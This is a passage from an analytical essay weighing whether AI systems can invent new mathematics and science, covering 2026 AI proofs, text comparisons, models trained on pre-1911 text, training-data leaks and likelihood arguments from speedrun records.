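The refutation also bears on Wolf's complaint that models don't overturn what they have learned. The models disproved the hypothesis even though their training text must have included many papers that assumed it. OpenAI's October release also settled a question about quantum computers that Aaronson helped to pose in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. These models can evidently contradict expert opinion when a proof is available. Copernicus had no proof, so these results don't fully meet Wolf's standard, but they come closer to it than the AI results he dismissed in advance.

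### What written accounts can show

Few people can judge the proofs, so one might look for signs of originality in how AI systems and people write about their results. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI accounts with 58 human papers on the same 11 problems, making 31 comparisons between texts of similar length. Statistical models scored each text on six qualities, based mostly on its words and phrases. The table shows the average difference between the AI and human texts, in units of the usual spread among human papers.

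| Emphasis of the text | AI score minus human score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the stated problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Extending the result to other cases | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

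AI accounts put more emphasis on solving problems and connecting fields, while human papers had more about methods, limits and what to ask next. This is consistent with the view that AI is skilled at recombining existing methods but doesn't look for new questions.

The evidence is weak, though. Most of the problems were still open when people wrote about them, and an author with a partial result tends to discuss what remains, whereas the AI accounts mostly announced solutions. Of the 58 human papers, 35 were about just two problems, both on the motion of fluids, and five problems had only one paper each. A single paper has no spread to measure a difference against, and Ding doesn't explain how the calculation handles this.

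The main comparison also used summaries of the AI work. Ding repeated it with complete AI texts for the five problems where these were available. Every difference was in the same direction, but the difference for later questions shrank from 1.09 to 0.11, and five of the six intervals included zero.

As Ding acknowledges, even a perfect comparison of texts would show little about how anyone found the results. Authors write papers after the work is over and leave out most of what happened. For example, one of OpenAI's proofs is about electrically charged particles moving near the speed of light. Xie found that the summary of the AI's reasoning cited related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the finished paper never mentioned it. Someone who read only the paper would have thought the approach more original than it was.

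The logical structure of proofs may be more informative than their prose. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each relied on. AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human ones, and more likely to diverge from human proofs on complex propositions. The models weren't simply reproducing Euclid's proofs, which they had almost certainly read. But they shared habits with one another, as research agents also tend to do when choosing ideas.

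### Whether theorems are the point

Some mathematicians think proofs were never the most important part of their work. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao observes that solving problems used to go together with other goals, such as building theories and training students, so mathematicians could use it to measure progress in general. He expects this measure to become unreliable if AI companies pursue solutions for their own sake, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

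According to Tao, a proof fully contributes to mathematics only after someone has found it, verified it and explained it clearly, other mathematicians have absorbed it, and it has entered the textbooks in its most natural form. He considers that last stage the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up. AI systems also depend on it, because they learned from theories that people had already organized.

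David Bessis, a mathematician who left academic research to found a machine learning company, says the creative work in mathematics comes before the proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) uses one of his own best results as an example. The theorem was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him solve a well-known problem, and that solution made his reputation. Bessis thinks the definitions were the greater achievement.

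If they are right, AI could still lack the most valuable research ability even if the 2026 proofs are correct and important. The best reply is that hard theorems often require good definitions, so solving a hard problem can be evidence that the solver found some. Bessis needed his definition to solve the well-known problem. The code in the Unique Games proof is also a definition, and the AI had to invent it because the existing ones weren't enough.

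His example also partly resembles recombination. He says he laid the groundwork for his theorem by taking about a dozen classical papers and replacing their axioms with slightly more general ones throughout. The change was small, but recognising that it was worth making took unusual judgment.

AI has also begun to help people understand mathematics. It helped write the shorter Riemann proof and the guides to it. Tao calls its explanations mixed so far, because it tends to dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the interesting ones. When AI polishes a text, it can also remove the signs of struggle that show readers where an argument is difficult. But Tao expects the explanations to improve.

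It is hard to say what AI would have to do to show real understanding. *Boston Review* describes several recent attempts by philosophers to define mathematical understanding, no two of which agree. De Toffoli and Duede emphasise that people can check an intelligible proof without having to trust anyone. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) defends human mathematical traditions while accepting that mathematics might continue without human participation. Neither argument rules out original research by AI.

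### Stated conjectures and chosen questions

The proofs show much more about AI's ability to invent methods than about its ability to choose questions. A stated conjecture is a fixed target, and Lean checks proofs almost perfectly. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but once they have, a wrong proof can't pass. Informal proofs are less reliable. The day after releasing 722 manuscripts in October, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and corrected 14 others.

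Unlike the scores in a speedrun, a Lean check gives no credit for half a proof and doesn't show whether an unfinished approach is promising. To find a proof hundreds of pages long, a system has to choose intermediate goals and decide when to abandon them. That takes a kind of research taste, and the results suggest that the best systems now have a good deal of it, or can try enough approaches to manage without it. The companies haven't said how many attempts failed, so we can't tell how much of the success came from taste and how much from trying many approaches.

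The famous problems came from people. Riemann posed his hypothesis, Khot posed the Unique Games Conjecture, and mathematicians had spent years establishing that both were worth solving. According to a discussion with Tao that OpenAI published in March 2026, AI was most useful where solutions were easy to verify, while frontier research still depended on people to set goals. Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. Wolf could accept that comparison and repeat his reply that someone else had invented the game.

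There are some cases in which computers helped to pose the question. Ding mentions two from 2021. A program called the Ramanujan Machine searched for formulas that seemed to give exact values of well-known constants, such as

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

The program proposed formulas as conjectures for others to prove. But its designers had chosen the type of formula and the constants, so it found new questions only within a set they had defined.

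In the other case, researchers trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot from its geometry. The network's success suggested a connection that nobody had expected. Mathematicians decided that the connection was interesting, worked out how to state it as a conjecture, found that their first version was false, and proved a corrected one.

One of Patel's new goalposts on the Dwarkesh Podcast was the creation of new concepts, and the October release may already contain a useful one. One proof was about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, and showed that a certain calculation needs very large circuits if they have only three layers. To do this, the AI devised a lemma, or intermediate result, for simplifying such circuits. Xie used it to obtain a bound for every fixed number of layers from three up:

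size ≥ 2^(c × (n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1)))

Here n is the length of the input, D is the number of layers and c is a positive constant that depends on D. Xie plans to publish the full proof separately. The AI's lemma was therefore useful beyond the theorem it was made for, which is one sign of a good concept. Similarly, the company Axiom extended the method of the Riemann proof to many related number systems within ten days, although its result still depends on three published theorems. In both cases, though, the next question was obvious to a specialist.

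The mathematicians Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, whom McBurnett quotes, expect AI to help with questions "by enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked". This could happen even if people still ask the questions, because every new method makes some previously hopeless questions worth considering. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July but says he held his views before then.

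There is no clear case of AI posing an important new question, but this is only weak evidence that it can't. Companies aimed their systems at solving famous conjectures, where everyone would recognise success immediately. Mathematicians also might not have recognised such a question yet, just as they took years to recognise the importance of Galois's notes.

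## Evidence that would tell the views apart

Two views explain equally well why AI has not yet posed an important new question. One is that models can't because they only rearrange what they have learned. The other is that they lack research taste, so they might pose thousands of questions without knowing which to pursue. To choose between them, we need observations for which the two views lead to different predictions.

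The table shows what a strict version of each view implies for five observations. Few defenders of these views have committed to such predictions, so most of the entries are inferences. If two predictions in the same table row have the same symbol († or ‡), they agree, so that observation can't decide between those two views.

| Observation | AI only recombines | All invention is recombination | Frontier research is open-ended | Recombination is enough |
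|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between agents' results with and without a given metric | Small for new methods, since agents find none either way | No larger than for people | Large † | Large †, but overall progress continues |
| Share of invented methods as models and compute grow | Stays near zero † | Rises to the human share | Rises only for goals that people set | Can stay near zero † |
| AI-originated methods in other groups' large training runs | Adaptations of known methods † | Some inventions too ‡ | Some inventions too, for goals that people set ‡ | Mostly adaptations of known methods † |
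| Rediscovery of a later idea by a model trained only on earlier text | Fails if the idea needs a new concept | Succeeds once the model is good enough † | Succeeds if people state the problem † | No prediction |
| AI-chosen question or measure that researchers take up | Almost never † | As often as for people, once models choose well | Almost never, until models have taste † | No prediction |

Some of these views are compatible. Someone who believes both that all invention is recombination and that frontier research is open-ended would expect models to invent methods freely but struggle to choose goals.

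Agents have done well in speedruns and badly in the shadow evaluations, which suggests a large gap between work with and without a metric. But those tasks also differed in many other ways. In a cleaner experiment, every agent would get the same question and budget, only half would get a score to improve, and the same hidden criteria would decide how good all the results were. People would have to do the task too, because a score also makes research easier for them. The figure of interest is

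(agents with a metric − agents without) − (people with a metric − people without)

If agents scored 80 with a metric and 40 without, and people scored 70 and 60, the agents' gap would be 30 points larger than people's. A much larger gap for agents would count against the view that AI faces no special obstacle, but Clark could accept it because he thinks labs can progress without radical ideas. To test his view, we would have to see whether progress slows once agents have taken over most of the work that has a metric.

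Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that scaling AI won't automatically lead to paradigm shifts. A study testing this claim should report both the number of inventions and their share of all the methods produced. If an agent with a small budget produces 3 inventions among 100 methods, and one with a large budget produces 10 among 1,000, the share falls from 3% to 1% even though the number more than triples.

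Adoption in large training runs is a demanding test of a method's usefulness. A lab that uses a bad optimizer for a trillion-parameter model can waste millions of dollars, so its decision to adopt one is stronger evidence than a reviewer's score. The adopters should be independent, since a company has other reasons to use and publicise its own AI's method. However, labs keep many methods secret, and adoption doesn't show how original a method is. Judging that would still require tracing where its ideas came from.

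Researchers could receive unlabeled suggestions from AI and from people for research questions and measures, and choose which ones to spend their own time on. The study would also have to report how many suggestions came from AI and how many from people, because a model can offer thousands and succeed with one by luck.

### The historical-cutoff test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of general AI. Developers would train a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have since tried versions of this test, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

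General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. It is a good test case because much of what Einstein needed was already in print. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws predict. Einstein didn't need many new measurements, so the limit that Kimuya and colleagues see in tasks that need later information hardly applies.

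The exact cutoff year makes a big difference. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he proposed that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have both ideas in its training data, at least in German. It would still have to turn them into a theory of curved spacetime, which took Einstein years. A model with a 1900 cutoff would have to come up with both ideas as well.

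In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models can't come up with such ideas. He distinguishes deduction (working out what follows from a rule), induction (finding a rule in many examples) and abduction (inventing an explanation for a single surprising result). He thinks Einstein managed abduction by using thought experiments to connect abstract symbols with physical sensation. On this account, a model might derive results from Einstein's premises but wouldn't come up with those premises.

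Researchers could test this by giving the model the premises in only half of the runs. If it succeeded only in those runs, the result would support Zahavy's view. If it failed both with and without the premises, it might simply be weak at physics.

### What models trained on old text have done

The closest attempt at a test so far is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher, who trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in separate packets of energy. But Hla reports that it mostly failed and often just imitated the language of old physics books.

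Even the good answer is hard to interpret. Newton had thought light consisted of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory at length, so the model may have been repeating an old idea that resembles a later one. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, which was one of Einstein's routes to general relativity. Success after that hint would have shown only that the model could develop a premise it had been given.

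We can't learn much from its failures either, because these models are very weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, introduced TypewriterLM and compared it with several other models, including GPT-1900, which appears to be Hla's model. They tested the models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and on questions about historical events. The events columns give the share of questions on which a version trained to answer questions showed real knowledge of the event, even if it got the year wrong.

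| Model | Last year of text | Easy science | Harder science | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested | not tested |

Most of the science questions have four options, so GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder ones. The modern wording may have made the questions harder for models trained on old text, but a model at this level would probably fail to discover relativity whichever view is right. Before asking a model to invent a theory, researchers should check that it can use the theory once someone has explained it.

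The largest of these models is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, repeat Hassabis's question but report no attempt to answer it. They tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text, which predates digital computers, could learn to program in Python from a few examples. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. Given a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the inverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that it could apply the idea of an inverse in an unfamiliar notation, which is generalisation, but a very small step.

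A test also needs a clear standard for success, because a model can make good predictions with a bad theory. 张 describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law for each system. Before a model is credited with finding a theory, it should therefore have to state the theory and apply it to new cases.

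### Scarce data and leaked hindsight

Developers can't simply collect more text from 1911. TypewriterLM's training collection has 54 billion tokens. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of it, though many of its books also cover science. The collection for talkie has 260 billion, mostly in English, while Einstein published his early papers in German. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but the original ChatGPT was far from making discoveries in physics.

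The text is also full of errors because software has to read it from scanned pages. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ordinary scans achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern AI systems read scans more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

Later knowledge gets in by other routes too. Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, but the model could name Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936, list laws he had signed, and give information about the United Nations. Leaks like these can come from modern introductions to old books or from wrong dates in library records. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to records that date a journal by its first year, which let volumes from decades later pass their filter. One of these leaks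 was the source of TypewriterLM's knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Dating journals this way is a particular problem for physics, where important journals have run for a very long time. The *Philosophical Magazine*, for example, began in 1798.

The low figures in the last column of the table may understate the problem, because a leak shows up only if the model can recall the leaked text. TypewriterLM answered correctly for 20.3% of the earlier events and 0.6% of the later ones. If it recalls both kinds equally well, about 3% of the later events were in its training text (0.6/20.3). Some correct answers may have been guesses, but even one leaked article about Einstein could spoil a test on relativity.

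Researchers also check for leaks of later text by measuring how hard it is for a model to predict a description of an event. A model trained only on text up to 1913 should find later events harder to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) shows why this check isn't enough. Its model was trained on classical Chinese text up to 1840, and later events were gradually harder for it to predict, with no sudden jump at the cutoff. The rise began before 1840, partly because the main court chronicles in the training text end in 1820. Other models trained on old text showed a similar rise, including one whose training collection contained the test text itself.

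Teaching the model to hold a conversation can introduce more hindsight. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and a smaller version of talkie wrote in modern-looking lists after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by building answers almost entirely from words in the original source passages, but this greatly limited what they could teach. Reinforcement learning on old mathematics problems might be a better compromise, since a program can check the answers without adding modern ideas.

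Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly connected to the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrote famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. This makes an answer harder to recall, but a model that has read about the discovery may still recognise it.

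More recent cutoffs would solve some of these problems. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A larger model with a 2016 cutoff could try to improve on the recurrent translation programs of the time. Nearly all the parts of the transformer had been published by then, and the model could run experiments, which it can't easily do for gravity. Wolf suggested testing models on a recent discovery they shouldn't know about and seeing whether they start asking the right questions. Epoch AI's InnovationEval also withholds a recent discovery, but it gives agents the goal, so it doesn't test whether they would come up with the question themselves.

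Researchers should also test models on many smaller discoveries instead of a single major one. Levine and colleagues suggest some that came after 1930, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent and Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers. With a hundred discoveries of varying difficulty, researchers could compare success rates as models improve. A steady rise would be evidence against the view that models can't make such discoveries in principle, even if they still couldn't rediscover general relativity.

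### How much four speedrun records show

Small numbers are also a problem in the evidence we already have. In the later part of the NanoGPT speedrun, about a third of the records were inventions, but none of the four records with AI contributors was. Suppose agents really invent as often as people do. The chance of seeing no inventions in four records is then

(2/3)⁴ = 0.198, or about 20%

If agents' true rate is only 5%, the chance is

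0.95⁴ = 0.815, or about 81%

The second figure is about four times the first. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result favours one explanation over the other. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one roughly an 80% chance of being right, and someone who initially thought the human rate four times as likely should now be undecided.

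For n records in a row without an invention, the ratio is

[0.95 / (2/3)]ⁿ = 1.425ⁿ

The ratio reaches 17 after eight records and 24 after nine. If we wanted a ratio of at least 20 before drawing a conclusion, we would need nine such records.

The 5% rate is an assumption. At 20%, the ratio for four records would be about 2. To show that agents never invent, we would also have to rule out the 5% rate. At the same standard, that would take 59 records in a row without an invention (1/0.95⁵⁹ is just over 20). Even then, the result would fit both the view that AI only recombines and the view that recombination is enough.

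The calculation also treats the records as independent. Ten runs of the same model tend to produce the same ideas, so they provide less evidence than ten records from different systems.

### Confounds and how to reduce them

More records would reduce the effect of chance, but they wouldn't remove errors that affect every record in the same way. One such error is contamination, where a model's training data includes the answers, which makes the model look more inventive than it is. Besides withholding answers, investigators can test for contamination by giving the same question to models trained before and after its answer became public. If the newer model does much better on that question but only slightly better on similar questions whose answers are still secret, the answer was probably in its training data.

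Unreported failures have a similar effect, because a company can make many attempts and announce only the successes. To prevent this, investigators can publish the number of runs and the budget before they start, then report every result. Human researchers would need to keep the same records, because they usually don't publish their failures either.

It is also hard to know how much people contributed to an agent's success. A few hints can help a lot, because an expert who answers ten yes-or-no questions can narrow 1,024 possible directions down to one. A study could measure the effect of this help by logging every human message and randomly assigning some agents to work without any. If experts also worked on the problem without agents, investigators could tell whether the agent had added anything to their ideas.

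Reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may be too harsh or too easily impressed. To reduce this bias, investigators could put AI and human papers in the same format, mix them together, and then ask the reviewers to guess which are which. If reviewers guess correctly much more than half the time, they aren't blind to authorship. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewers also knew their own answer to the question, so a second group who didn't know it would be useful. For historical tests, investigators could mix a model's answers with mistaken passages by physicists of the period. Judges who find hints of quantum theory in those passages too are probably reading later knowledge into them.

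The choice of primitives affects the comparison even when everything else is right. If a classifier decided that one of the four AI speedrun records was an invention after all, the likelihood ratio would become

(0.05 / 0.333) × 1.425³ = 0.43

The evidence would then favour the human rate by about 2.3 to 1. One disputed label would have reversed the result. To make such reversals less likely, investigators should fix the list of primitives and the rules for classifying methods before they see the results. Several people should then classify human and AI methods without knowing which are which, and report how often they disagree. Investigators could also repeat the analysis with smaller and larger primitives. If agents invent less often than people at every size, the difference is probably real. If the difference appears only when whole published methods are the primitives, agents and people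 may differ mainly in the size of the parts they combine.
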